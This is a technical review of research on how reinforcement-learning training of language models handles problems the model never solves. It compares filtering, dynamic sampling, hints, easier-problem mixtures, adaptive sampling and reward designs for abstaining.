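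The test can discard sound problems and keep faulty ones. If a problem makes a particular mistake likely, most rollouts may give the same wrong answer, and the test would then discard a sound problem, possibly one of the most useful for training. It also misses an underspecified problem if different readings lead to different answers, and a wrong reference answer if the problem is so hard that the model's answers vary. In Mistral's recipe, the test made no difference to never-solved problems because the difficulty filter had already removed them, so it flagged suspect reference answers only among problems that the grader had solved at least once. A developer who wanted to recover never-solved problems could use the same agreement to separate the probably faulty ones from the probably hard ones, but Mistral published no counts of how many would fall into each group.

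Mistral repaired some of the faults it found in programming problems. It ran the available solutions to each problem on all of its tests and discarded a test if the solutions disagreed too much about the output. If they mostly agreed but none of them passed, Mistral assumed that the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common one. Otherwise, a single wrong test would have caused every correct program to be scored as a failure.

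Strong models can inspect the problems directly, but their verdicts are not fully reliable. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models check 150 mathematics problems that the team had generated by machine, and all three rejected 8% of the answers. But they caution that a judge may fail to confirm a correct answer because the problem is too hard for it. This risk is greatest for problems that other models never solve.

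### What happens to them during ordinary training

Zhu and Han followed their 147 problems through an ordinary GRPO run on the full set of 2,000. The run lasted 1,200 steps, each with 128 problems and eight rollouts per problem, so training went through the data about 77 times and made some 600 attempts at each problem. Average pass@8 on the 147 rose from about 2% to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. At the end, more than three quarters of them still had no success in eight attempts. (The limit of 8,192 tokens was rather short, so truncation may explain some of these.)

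A flat average can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier anonymous version of *POPE*, tracks the share of problems that a model fails in all 16 rollouts during a typical training run. The share falls and then rises. After about step 150, the unsolved problems include some that the model could solve before training.

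Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked more closely at the moment when a problem gets its first success. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems for ten steps, then continued training from the step with the most first successes in two versions that differed only in the random sampling of rollouts. They counted a problem as solved if any of 64 rollouts was correct. In one version, averaged over three runs, 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way, a net gain of about 4. In the other version, the counts were about 118 and 103, a net gain of about 15.

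Much of this movement between solved and unsolved could be sampling noise. With 64 rollouts per check, a problem with a constant pass rate of 1% would change labels from one check to the next about half the time. A problem that goes from unsolved to solved may therefore have had the same pass rate at both checks.

Zhu and colleagues found that more of the uncertainty in failed rollouts came near the beginning on problems the model later solved than on those it did not go on to solve. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's choice at each token, which is high when probability is spread over many continuations and low when one dominates, and compared the first fifth of each rollout with the whole rollout. The result makes some sense, since a model whose opening steps still vary has more chance of finding a workable approach. But the problems it later solved may also have had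 higher pass rates all along, and the evidence comes from a single model over a few steps.

They used the pattern to give unequal advantages to the rollouts in a group where every answer was wrong, so that the group would produce an update. This raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024, or about three more problems, and by 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or about two more.

### Do easier problems help?

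One way to get a model to solve a hard problem is to train it on easier ones as well, in the hope that the skills carry over. Two careful experiments led to opposite conclusions about whether this works.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used an artificial task. The model is given the connections of a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a central node, and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the version with ten arms of ten nodes each, and training with a variant of GRPO left its success rate at zero.

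Three methods meant for sparse rewards also failed. The first assigns credit to each step by continuing the solution from before and after it and comparing how often the continuations succeed. When none succeed, both success rates are zero and the step gets no credit. The second used another model to judge the steps. That model could often solve the task, so it produced a signal, but the trained model's output degenerated into repeated words and characters. The third rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, and training became unstable.

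The model learned the ten-by-ten task, with no change to the algorithm, when half of its training data consisted of easier graphs with five arms of five nodes. Not every easy graph worked. The model learned to check only two arms before answering when the mixture included two-armed graphs. With arms of only two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection but not to go back and try another arm. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model learned them all, so a developer who doesn't know which difficulty is right might include the whole range.

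Qu and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems with no success in 128 rollouts, alone or together with easier problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. They also trained it with hints. The table gives the results on AIME 2025 and on the hard problems, which were tested without hints.

| Training data | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
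|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard, with and without hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

In the second row, ordinary reinforcement learning on only never-solved problems raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%. Adding easy problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but progress then stalled at a lower level. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to improve further on problems that already earn reward. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so updates that make it more consistent on easy problems can reduce its chances of finding anything new on hard ones.

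The disagreement with Prakash and Buvanesh stems partly from what each compares mixed training with. On the graph task, training on the hard version alone achieved nothing, so any success from a mixture is a gain. The hard mathematics problems had a small initial pass rate, so the model had some successes to learn from even when trained on them alone. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems improved on the starting model in both experiments. In mathematics, the easy problems also took up rollouts that could have gone to the hard ones, though this alone doesn't obviously explain why progress would stall.

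The other difference is how much the easy and hard problems have in common. Following an arm to its end, and going back if it is the wrong one, solves both small and large graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model only on the five-by-five graphs, and it solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. Two competition problems may share very little, so skill at one may not help with the other.

A smaller experiment by Qu and colleagues, who trained on one hard and one easy problem at a time, supports this explanation. An easy problem on an unrelated subject greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one did much less harm. It is unclear whether the related problem helped, because the text of *POPE* reports slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but the caption to the results reports slower learning. Either way, easier data seems most promising when it exercises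 the same method as the hard problem, which a general mixture of school and competition problems may not do.

### Do hints and solutions help?

A model can solve most of its never-solved problems while it has a hint. Zhu and Han gave Qwen3-1.7B increasing portions of DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to the 147 problems. Average pass@8 was 2.2% with no hint, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution, 53.6% with half and 85.4% with all of it. About 15% remained unsolved even with the complete solution. The 11 problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 got wrong could account for up to half of these.

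Lu and colleagues took 98 problems on which gpt-oss-120b had finished every rollout and got every answer wrong, but which a stronger model had solved. For each problem, they wrote a simpler subproblem that used some of the same reasoning. They added the subproblem and its worked solution to the prompt, after checking that this did not reveal the solution to the original. The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Sampling again without help would have solved a few of these problems, but average accuracy would have stayed far below half. On many of the problems, the model evidently had most of the ability it needed and lacked a particular step or idea.

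Training a model on problems with hints is useful only if what it learns carries over to problems without them. As hints, Qu and colleagues used the shortest opening of a human-written solution that allowed the model to succeed. They trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the same problems. This raised pass@16 without hints to 42.5%, ten points above training on the hard problems alone, and prevented most of the damage from easy problems. They attribute this to the model often restating and rechecking the hint as it reasons, which takes it through steps that it might also reach unaided. When they told the model not to repeat or refer back to the hint, it did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones, as this explanation predicts.

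Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, object that such training rewards the model for following hints that it won't have later. They weight each rollout by how likely the model would have been to write it without the hint, divided by how likely it was with the hint. If p is the pass rate without the hint and q the pass rate with it, the average weights are

successes: p/q, failures: (1 − p)/(1 − q)

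With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, a success has an average weight of 0.02 and a failure 1.98. When p is zero, successes have no weight, and the expected update under this idealised weighting is zero, as in ordinary GRPO. In practice the method weights each token separately, so a successful rollout can keep credit for the steps that the hint did not make more likely.

They tested this on 595 problems from the harder levels of MATH that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. Without hints, the starting model had a pass@16 of 4.7% on these problems. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 7.0%, and the weighted method raised it to 14.8%, which left about 85% of the problems unsolved after 16 attempts. Their own version of the *POPE* method reached 13.2%, compared with the 42.5% that Qu and colleagues obtained. The results also differed under ordinary training, at 7.0% against 32.9%, so the choice of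 model and the amount of training probably explain more of the gap than the hints do.

Zhu and Han withdrew their hints gradually. On each visit to a problem, their software picked a random hint length up to that problem's maximum. If at least half of the rollouts succeeded with a hint shorter than the maximum, that length became the new maximum, which never rose. By the end of training, about 60% of visits involved no hint. They trained on 128 of the never-solved problems and tested on 22 others that the starting model had also failed 64 times. Average accuracy on those 22, without hints, rose from 0.6% to 31.8%, compared with 23.9% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. A set of 22 is tiny, but these are new problems, so the model can't have improved on them by memorising answers.

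Training the model to copy solutions directly has worked less well. Qu and colleagues found that supervised training on full human solutions gave a pass@16 of only 12.4% on the hard problems and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are terse, and imitating them seems to disrupt the long, self-correcting reasoning the model relies on. Zhu and Han found that training on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 39.8%, while their gradual hints raised it to 47.3% with the same problems and solutions.

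Training on a few teacher solutions may still be useful as a start. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each problem up to 256 times to find the limit of a model's ability. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, half of them never solved, before reinforcement learning. Across five models, three rounds of this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

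### How many could be recovered, and should a model decline them?

Four of these studies retested never-solved problems without hints, before training or after it.

| Study | Failures before selection | Measure | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with hints or new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 8 of 8 | pass@8 | 9.5% | Not reported | 25.0% |
| Zhu and Han | 64 of 64 | pass@8 | 2.2% | About 24% | Not reported |
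| Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues | 64 of 64 | pass@16 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| Qu and colleagues | 128 of 128 | pass@16 | 7.4% | 32.9% | 42.5% |

The 25.0% in the first row comes from training on new problems that Lu and colleagues built from the hard ones. They broke each hard problem into simpler parts, wrote new versions of the parts, recombined them, and kept the resulting problems that the model solved sometimes but not always.

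With the best available help, models came to solve between about 15% and 43% of never-solved problems at least once in 8 or 16 unaided attempts. A second sample would have recovered some of these without training, and training added roughly 10 to 35 percentage points. In the last three rows, the model had trained on the test problems, so it may have memorised some answers. All of these models are small or medium-sized, though, and a stronger model or longer training might recover more. A raw dataset with many wrong reference answers would probably yield less.

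Whether a never-solved problem is a good example for teaching a model to say "I don't know" depends on why it was never solved. If the reference answer is wrong, the model's answer may have been correct, and training it to decline would teach it to withhold that answer. If the problem is underspecified, declining or asking for clarification is appropriate however capable the model becomes. If the output was truncated, the model needs a higher output limit or a shorter solution.

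For problems that are merely hard, the right response depends on the current pass rate. Under a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, an attempt with pass rate p earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Answering earns more on average than declining only when the pass rate p is above one half. After the most successful training by Qu and colleagues, the average pass rate on the hard problems was still only 15.5%, and answering a problem with that pass rate would earn −0.69 on average. A problem can therefore be worth keeping because the model could learn to solve it, even if the model should decline it for now. Any "decline" label would need to change as the model improves, and rewarding the model for declining could stop it from making the attempts through which it would improve.

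## How much does discarding never-solved problems improve training?

There is little evidence that discarding never-solved problems, by itself, makes a model more accurate. In a direct test on a small model, a filter that dropped only those problems did slightly worse than no filter. Developers report gains from pass-rate filters, but these filters usually also drop the problems that the model always solves, and they replace the problems they remove. The best-supported gain, two to four points in small models, comes from a much stricter rule that keeps only problems the model currently solves about half the time.

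### Dropping groups and refilling the batch

Dynamic sampling drops all-wrong and all-correct groups, then draws new problems until the batch is full. The refilling probably matters more than the dropping. Suppose 40% of the groups in a batch of 512 give no signal, under a binary reward with no KL penalty. If the software drops those groups without replacing them, the update still uses the same 307 informative groups. The average gradient per group grows because the software divides by a smaller number, but common optimisers such as AdamW divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a steady increase.

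If the software samples about 853 groups to fill the batch with 512 informative ones, the random error in the gradient falls by about 23%, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of informative groups. All-wrong and all-correct groups both contribute nothing to the gradient, so replacing either kind helps in the same way. A filter that replaces only all-wrong groups should therefore bring part of the benefit, because some of the replacements will be informative.

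*DAPO* reports only the combined effect of discarding never-solved and always-solved problems, a method it calls dynamic sampling. ByteDance's team started with ordinary GRPO, which scored 30 on AIME 2024, and added other techniques one at a time until the score reached 42. Adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50. The team averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, so luck in answering explains little of the eight-point rise, though two training runs can also differ by chance. The team reported no run with dynamic sampling alone and none that discarded only one kind of problem. Since they introduced the method because always-solved problems were becoming more common during training, discarding those may well account for much of the gain.

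Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) got much smaller gains from the same recipe in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They trained two Qwen3 base models on ByteDance's 17,000 problems, once with GRPO and once with the full recipe. The full recipe raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 34.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.7% to 41.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Dynamic sampling accounts for only part of these gains, unless some of ByteDance's other techniques lowered accuracy. However, the models were smaller than ByteDance's 32-billion-parameter model, and the team limited responses to about 4,000 tokens, compared with ByteDance's 20,000.

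### Dropping one end at a time

Bae and colleagues tested the two ends of the pass-rate range separately. They gave Qwen2.5-3B brief supervised training and then 256 steps of GRPO, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Every filter worked online and refilled the batch to 16 problems, so the filtered runs differ only in which pass rates they allowed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

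| Groups kept | Average score, 3B model |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0 (never-solved dropped) | 24.9 |
| Above 0.2 | 25.9 |
| Above 0.4 | 23.8 |
| Below 1 (always-solved dropped) | 24.2 |
| Below 0.8 | 24.8 |
| Below 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Between 0 and 1 (both dropped) | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

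All six one-sided filters did worse than plain GRPO. This is odd, because replacing a group that provides no gradient with a random other group should help slightly or have no effect. Bae and colleagues suggest that a two-sided filter balances the reinforcement of good attempts against the penalties for bad ones, but the advantages in every GRPO group already sum to zero, whichever problems the filter keeps.

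Chance is a simpler explanation for the never-solved result. The gap between 26.3 and 24.9 amounts to one problem on AIME and three on AMC, another school contest, since the differences on the other three benchmarks nearly cancel out. (The AMC scores fit a set of 83 problems, although the paper gives 40.) Bae and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so readers can't tell from these figures how much scores would vary between repeats of the same run.

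The reward also makes this an imperfect test. A rollout could earn one point for a correct answer, up to one for following the required format, and up to one for keeping to English, but the filter was based only on correctness. Under plain GRPO, sixteen wrong rollouts could therefore still differ in reward and teach the model something about format, and the filter discarded that signal. The result is fair evidence that dropping never-solved problems brought no visible benefit in this setup, and weak evidence that it did harm.

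Discarding both the easiest and the hardest problems raised the average score to a reported 27.3. The five benchmark scores listed for that run average 28.1, so one of the published figures must be wrong, but the gain is between one and two points either way. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 0.3 points, from 39.6 with plain GRPO to 39.9 with the two-sided filter.

The strict band of 0.3 to 0.7 did better on both models, scoring 30.1 on the smaller and 41.8 on the larger, which is 3.8 and 2.2 points above plain GRPO. On the AMC benchmark, the larger model gained 4.8 points over plain GRPO. The abstract reports gains of up to 12 points, which for this model is the difference between its AMC score and its score before any reinforcement learning. Scores rose steadily from the loosest band to the strict ones, so chance is a less likely explanation here than for any single comparison.

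The strict band discards far more than never-solved problems. It keeps a group of 16 rollouts only if 5 to 11 succeed, so it also rejects groups with one to four successes, which GRPO could have learned from. Its benefit is therefore weak evidence about the effect of discarding never-solved problems. On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the 3B model improved most over plain GRPO at the third and fourth of five difficulty levels, by almost eight points at each. At the hardest level it gained 1.5 points, or about two problems.

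Bae and colleagues also compared online and offline filters, using a pass-rate band of 0.2 to 0.8 for both. Training with the online filter gave a score of 29.8. An offline filter based on the 3B model's own pass rates before reinforcement learning gave 26.3, the same as no filter. An offline filter based on the pass rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a stronger model, gave 28.4.

The stronger model's pass rates worked better than the 3B model's own, probably because the 3B model's starting pass rates soon became outdated as it improved. Bae and colleagues found that the stronger model's pass rates on the training problems were higher than the 3B model's at the start of training but lower than the 3B model's afterward, so the two matched at some point in the middle of the run. Mistral's decision to grade problems for *Magistral* with a more capable model fits this result, though the differences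 among the offline filters are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

### Removing easy or hard problems before training

In Polaris, An and colleagues tested the effect of removing easy problems. They started with 40,000 problems and removed those the model always solved. Training on the remaining 26,000 gave better results than training on the full set or on only the 19,000 that the model solved at most four times in eight. On the full set, the average reward of their 7-billion-parameter model had quickly passed 0.7, which suggested that the data was too easy for it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved a good deal on the same data.

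All three sets contain the same never-solved problems, so the experiment can't show what removing them would do. Cutting the set from 26,000 to 19,000 problems raised the share of never-solved problems by about a third, and An and colleagues attribute the poorer result to too many hard problems. But the cut also removed 7,000 problems that the model solved in five to seven of eight attempts, and losing those could explain the result just as well.

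The benefit of dropping always-solved problems seems to conflict with the score of 24.2 that Bae and colleagues got from dropping them online. Their data may have contained fewer such problems, and their scores are noisy. An and colleagues plot their results as curves but give no scores in the text, so it is hard to tell how large their gain was.

Training on hard problems may lower the scores of very small models. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on four subjects from MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained one version of each model on all five levels and another on levels 1 to 3 only, which took about 45% as many steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% after training on the easier levels and 36.6% after training on all five.

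The same model did better when trained without hard problems, even on hard test problems. It solved 29.0% of level 4 test problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all levels. At level 5, it solved 14.9% and 12.5%, respectively. The half-billion-parameter model also did better without the hard levels, by 2.8 points overall, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47% either way.

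A shorter run can sometimes beat a longer one whatever the data, so as a control, Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample from all five levels, the same size as the set from levels 1 to 3. It did worse than the model trained on the full data. This rules out shorter training as the explanation and suggests that an easy problem helped this model more than an average one.

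The study provides only limited evidence about never-solved problems. Its levels reflect human judgement, which can differ considerably from a model's pass rate. After training on all levels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about one in eight level-5 problems, so it could solve many of those problems, and there may have been some level-3 problems it could not solve. The level-4 figures are also simple averages over four subjects. Geometry rose from 12.0% to 23.2%, which accounts for two thirds of the gap, while number theory did not change.

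The reward was also unusual in that it deducted about two points for a wrong answer at the hardest levels, but six for an answer that the checker couldn't extract. If all four rollouts in a group failed and only one of them lacked a readable answer, GRPO would push the model towards the three readable failures. Groups with no correct answer could therefore still contribute to the gradient, which they couldn't have done under a binary reward. Some of the damage that Yadav and colleagues attribute to difficulty may come from training the model on differences between wrong answers.

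Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They supposed that a developer could train on only a tenth of GSM8K, a collection of 7,473 grade-school word problems. They selected that tenth in four ways, using each model's success rate before training. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
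|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems beat training on a random selection, which is what a developer without a filter would use, by between one and five points. The gap between training on the hardest and easiest problems was larger, exceeding 30 points for two of the models. Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B versions on 15 problems from AIME 2025. The version trained on the hardest tenth solved 40.0% within eight attempts and the untrained model solved 33.3%, a difference of one problem.

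In this study, "hard" problems are those with the lowest success rates in five attempts, with no minimum rate. The hardest tenth can therefore include never-solved problems, and probably includes many. In a sample of 1,000 problems, the three models that Pikus and colleagues checked had success rates below 25% on 34% to 41% of the problems, which means at most one success in five attempts. The hardest tenth could easily consist mostly of problems with no successes. If so, a filter that dropped every problem with no success in five attempts might have removed much of the most useful data.

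However, five failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. When the two Qwen3 models and Phi-4 trained on the hardest tenth, between 30% and 40% of steps had both correct and wrong answers, compared with about 20% for the random tenth. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker at the start, the shares were 55% and 39%, respectively. Across models and selections, the share of such steps accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the models' improvement. The useful problems were thus those a model could sometimes solve or soon learned to solve.

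Many of the early failures may have had little to do with arithmetic. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it can't have started above 60.6%, which is low for a model of its size on grade-school problems. Unreadable answers or a tight length limit would produce such a score, and training can fix both problems quickly.

The findings of Yadav and Pikus are compatible if a problem's difficulty depends on the model. A level-5 competition problem is close to the limit of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model can do, while a 14-billion-parameter model has most of the ability it needs to solve any problem in GSM8K. The hardest problems in an easy collection can therefore be good training material, while those in a hard collection may be useless.

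### What refilling costs

If a share s of groups gives no signal, the software has to sample 1/(1 − s) groups for every one it keeps. He and colleagues found that 28–45% of groups gave no signal in their runs, which implies 1.4 to 1.8 times as much sampling. Hard data can require much more. Agrawal and colleagues found that two small models earned no reward on 79% and 83% of the DAPO-MATH problems before training, so replacing the discarded groups would at first multiply the sampling by about five or six, even if there were no problems that the models solved on every attempt.

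More rollouts do not necessarily increase training time proportionally. *DAPO*, from ByteDance, reports that dynamic sampling did not significantly affect total training time. When a system waits for every rollout to finish before it updates the model, a few very long ones determine how long the step takes, and additional rollouts can run alongside them as long as the hardware has spare capacity. The model also reached the same score in fewer steps. The additional rollouts still use computation that could have gone elsewhere.

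Developers can evidently use the method on a modest budget. In *Confucius3-Math*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used ByteDance's algorithm in the last two of three training stages for a 14-billion-parameter model aimed at Chinese school mathematics. They reported a training cost of $26,000, though they had also added their own techniques to improve data efficiency.

The number of rollouts needed rises quickly as filters get stricter, because chance alone excludes many suitable problems. With 16 rollouts, a band of 0.4 to 0.6 requires seven, eight or nine successes, and a problem with a true pass rate of 50% does so only 55% of the time. Its measured pass rate falls between 0.3 and 0.7 about 92% of the time. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, the narrower band overtook plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half as many steps, but it needed so many additional rollouts that training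 took longer overall. Its benchmark average was no better than the wider band's.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports a less favourable result. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Dynamic sampling increased the computation time of each step by more than 25%. Accuracy peaked at about step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling made less progress than the run without it. Lian got the best overall results with dynamic sampling turned off.

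Lian's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave only inferior ones, the best of which then earns a positive advantage. ByteDance's method can't do this, because it keeps or discards each group of answers whole. Either Lian's software removed individual answers, in which case the experiment tested a different method, or the slowdown needs another explanation. The added computation is believable in either case, but the loss of accuracy is a single result from one small model on one narrow task.

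### Does the filter punish more than it rewards?

Gan and colleagues raise a theoretical objection to dynamic sampling. They compare the average advantage of wrong rollouts before and after the filter removes uniform groups, and they do the same for correct rollouts. For a problem with pass rate p and groups of G rollouts, they prove that filtering multiplies these averages by

correct rollouts: 1 / (1 − p^(G−1))

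wrong rollouts: 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

A wrong rollout belongs to an all-wrong group if the other G − 1 rollouts are also wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(G−1). Its advantage is then zero, and leaving out these zeros makes the average advantage larger in magnitude. The same argument applies to correct rollouts in all-correct groups.

On a hard problem, all-wrong groups are common and all-correct groups are very rare, so the two factors differ. With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the factor is 1.92 for wrong rollouts and almost exactly 1 for correct ones. With groups of 16, the factor for wrong rollouts falls to 1.26. Gan and colleagues conclude that dynamic sampling teaches a model to avoid its mistakes on hard problems but makes it learn less from its rare successes.

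The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a model with a pass rate of 0.1 produces 100 groups of eight rollouts. On average, 720 of the rollouts are wrong, and about 344 of those are in all-wrong groups. The filter leaves 376 wrong rollouts with an average advantage 1.92 times as large as before the filter, so the total push against wrong answers is unchanged. The advantages within each remaining group are also unchanged and still sum to zero. Refilling adds mixed groups, which increase the push towards correct answers and the push away from wrong ones equally.

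Gan and colleagues' proposed fix has better support than their account of the problem. When fewer than half of a group's rollouts are correct, they double the advantage of the correct ones. This raised average accuracy from 34.6% to 39.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.5% to 46.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, both trained with dynamic sampling. Multiplying the advantage by 1.5 or 2.5 also raised accuracy, but by less.

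They tested the change only in combination with dynamic sampling, so their experiments can't show whether it corrects a fault in the filter or would help ordinary GRPO just as much. Their results do suggest that models can learn more from their rare successes than they do with the standard advantages. The change has no effect on never-solved problems, because they have no correct rollouts to amplify.

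### More attempts instead of a filter

A developer can also respond to a run of failures by giving the problem more attempts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, argue that most silent groups result from sampling too little. On a collection of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 26.5% of the time on a single attempt but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256. (They understate their own case at one point, where they give the chance of eight straight failures at a pass rate of 0.1 as 19%. It is 43%.)

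Their method begins with a different objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as an improvement from 50% to 51% on another. Xiong and colleagues maximise the average logarithm of the pass rate:

average of log p

Under this objective, raising a problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, because both double it. The gradient weights each problem by 1/p, where p is its pass rate, so the weight grows without limit as p approaches zero.

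Xiong and colleagues give hard problems more weight partly by sampling more rollouts for them, because multiplying a problem's gradient by 1/p, where p is its pass rate, has no effect when every rollout fails and the gradient is zero. In one version, they make the number of rollouts proportional to 1/√p and multiply the advantages by the remaining factor of 1/√p. A problem with a 4% pass rate then gets 2.5 times as many rollouts as one with a 25% pass rate.

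The software has to estimate a problem's pass rate, p, before it samples. Measuring p with a few trial rollouts would bring back the original difficulty, because many hard problems would appear to have a pass rate of zero. One solution is to estimate p from the problem's results in earlier passes over the data, giving older results less weight. The estimate starts from an assumed pass rate above zero and never reaches zero, so a never-solved problem stays in training. In a second version, the software needs no estimate and samples each problem until it has enough correct answers.

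Xiong and colleagues report that, for the same total amount of sampling, training with adaptive sampling converged up to twice as fast as training with a fixed number of rollouts per problem. Because the comparison is with uniform sampling, it does not show that giving a problem more attempts works better than refilling the batch with other problems. Refilling uses the additional rollouts on whichever problems give a signal most readily, while adaptive sampling uses them on problems where the signal is scarce and, under the logarithmic objective, more valuable.

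Adaptive sampling takes more compute as pass rates fall. A model needs 100 attempts on average for its first success at a pass rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. More attempts won't help if the reference answer is wrong or the problem is beyond the model's ability, so the estimating version caps the attempts for each problem. In the example from Xiong and colleagues, almost 19% of the problems were still unsolved after 256 attempts. A rule that samples most at the lowest pass rates will use many rollouts on such problems, and the model will learn nothing from them under GRPO.

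## How does the filter affect what a model can learn about declining?

With a binary reward, discarding never-solved problems doesn't directly reduce what a model learns about declining, because it couldn't have learned to decline from those problems anyway. The same problems reinforce declining most strongly under a ternary reward, but only some filters keep them. The table shows this for three groups of eight rollouts. The binary reward is 1 or 0, the ternary reward is +1, 0 or −1, and the last three columns give the GRPO advantage of each kind of rollout.

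| Group of eight | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 declined | Binary | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 declined | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 declined | Binary | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 wrong, 2 declined | Ternary | none present | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 declined | Ternary | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
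| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 declined | Ternary | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

### A binary reward never favours declining

In the first group, the model gives six wrong answers and says "I don't know" twice. Under the binary reward every advantage is 0, so dropping the group removes no reward signal. In the second group, the model gives four wrong answers, says "I don't know" twice, and solves the problem twice. The average reward rises to 0.25. Refusals and wrong answers both receive a reward of 0, so they have the same advantage of −0.58, and training makes both less likely.

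A refusal can't do better than zero under this reward, since it always earns the minimum. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, give the average for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If c is the chance that a rollout is correct, the average advantage of a rollout that gives no answer is

−c × (G − 1)/G

where G is the group size. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) puts the point slightly differently, stating that no reward signal touches declining when GRPO trains on GSM8K. That is true of groups with no correct answer. In the other groups a signal does reach declining, and it is negative.

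An online filter doesn't change this balance. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling replacements doesn't change the expected reward-driven push per rollout. It does change how much of that push goes into each update, because a refilled batch contains more groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, and every refusal in those groups has a negative advantage. Xiong and colleagues add that discarding steers training towards problems of middling difficulty. In the third row of the table, where half the rollouts are correct, each refusal has an advantage of −1.00 instead of −0.58.

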